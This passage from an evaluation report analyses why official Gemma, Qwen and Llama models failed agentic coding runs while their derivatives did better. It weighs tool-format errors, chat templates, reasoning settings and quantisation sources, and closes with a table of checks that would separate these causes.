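| With repairs | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under the strict format, the official model failed every run because of tool-protocol errors, while its derivative failed only one run for that reason. This difference has no obvious connection with safety. The repairs removed the tool failures, but the official model still had no successes, so formatting mistakes cannot fully explain its failures. The repairs also doubled the derivative's successes, which widened the gap in success rate from 10 to 20 points.

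However, a run with no recorded tool failure may still have gone badly because of the interface. When a model requests the same file list twice, the repairing controller opens the first relevant source file for it instead. The official model's average grounding score rose from 0.20 to 3.36 with the repairs, and some of that improvement probably came from the controller choosing the right file. A model that repeats a request may be misreading the reply, and opening a file would not fix that.

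A faulty chat template could cause such behaviour. In a discussion on the page for Google's *gemma-4-31B-it*, the template's maintainer reports that removing one line break made results at least 7% worse on tool-use benchmarks when the model was reasoning. On the page for Google's *gemma-4-26B-A4B-it*, a user proposed a correction because the template sometimes left out the marker that opens the model's turn after a tool result. Neither problem is known to have affected this study, whose controller prompts for commands as JSON text and may not use those parts of the template. But they show how a small difference in the template can matter more to an agent than to a chatbot, since the template is applied again after every command.

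The reasoning setting could also differ between the arms. Unsloth's *Gemma 4* guide explains that a marker at the start of the system prompt turns reasoning on, and that the larger models may still write an empty reasoning block when it is off. If only one arm reasoned, or if the parser handled the empty block in only one arm, the two versions would no longer be matched. If reasoning was off in both, the comparison would be fair, but Google's published scores would be too high a standard for either.

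Some pairs may also be mismatched because their quantised files came from different providers. For Gemma 26B, the official model's file came from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models, and the derivative's came from TrevorJS. For Qwen, Alibaba's own team supplied the official model's file and bartowski supplied the derivative's. Only the Llama pair clearly had both files from one source, also bartowski, and its derivative did worst of all, so sharing a quantiser did not prevent a large gap. Unsloth reports that its Gemma 4 files stay closer to the full-precision model's token probabilities than other providers' files do, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

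Quantisation can also change the way an agent fails. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), an 11-billion-parameter model had to average two of four readings without tools. At 8 bits it usually averaged all four, while at 4 bits it failed to follow the required protocol. The test had only ten instances at each precision, but it shows that an evaluator who finds more protocol failures in one arm can't assume that safety training caused them. But a different quantiser seems unlikely to explain Gemma's whole gap. The losses from ordinary 4-bit quantisation described earlier were mostly a few points, far too small to take a capable programming model to zero.

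### Checks that would separate the causes

The easiest check is to give the official model a public coding test on the same server, with the same file and settings, and compare the result with a published score obtained under similar conditions. This takes an hour or two and needs no derivative. Each of the other checks changes one part of the set-up.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
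|---|---|---|
| Faulty serving of the official model | Run a public coding test with a known score | The score is far below the published one |
| Tool format | Put the relevant file in the prompt and ask for a plain answer, without tools | The official model solves the control tasks and the gap shrinks |
| Chat template | Compare the rendered text, then run both models with each template | The gap changes with the template |
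| Reasoning setting | Run both arms with reasoning on, then off | The gap is large only when the settings differ |
| Quantiser | Quantise both models with the same tool, or run both at full precision | The gap shrinks |
| Side effects of the alteration | Make several copies with similar changes that have nothing to do with refusals | Those copies also beat the official model at coding |

A faulty template and the alteration may cause the gap together. A derivative might handle the faulty template better than the original model does because its author trained it further on similar text. Correcting the template would then remove most of the gap, even though the alteration contributed to it. Running both models with both templates would reveal this.

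David and Gervais recorded the file hash, tokeniser, template, precision and generation settings for every run, so another team could start on these checks without guessing the original set-up. A future study could also run the controls first. The Gemma pairs needed only 400 control runs in total, and seeing two official models fail every ordinary programming task would have been a good reason to inspect the server and the controller before starting 900 security runs.
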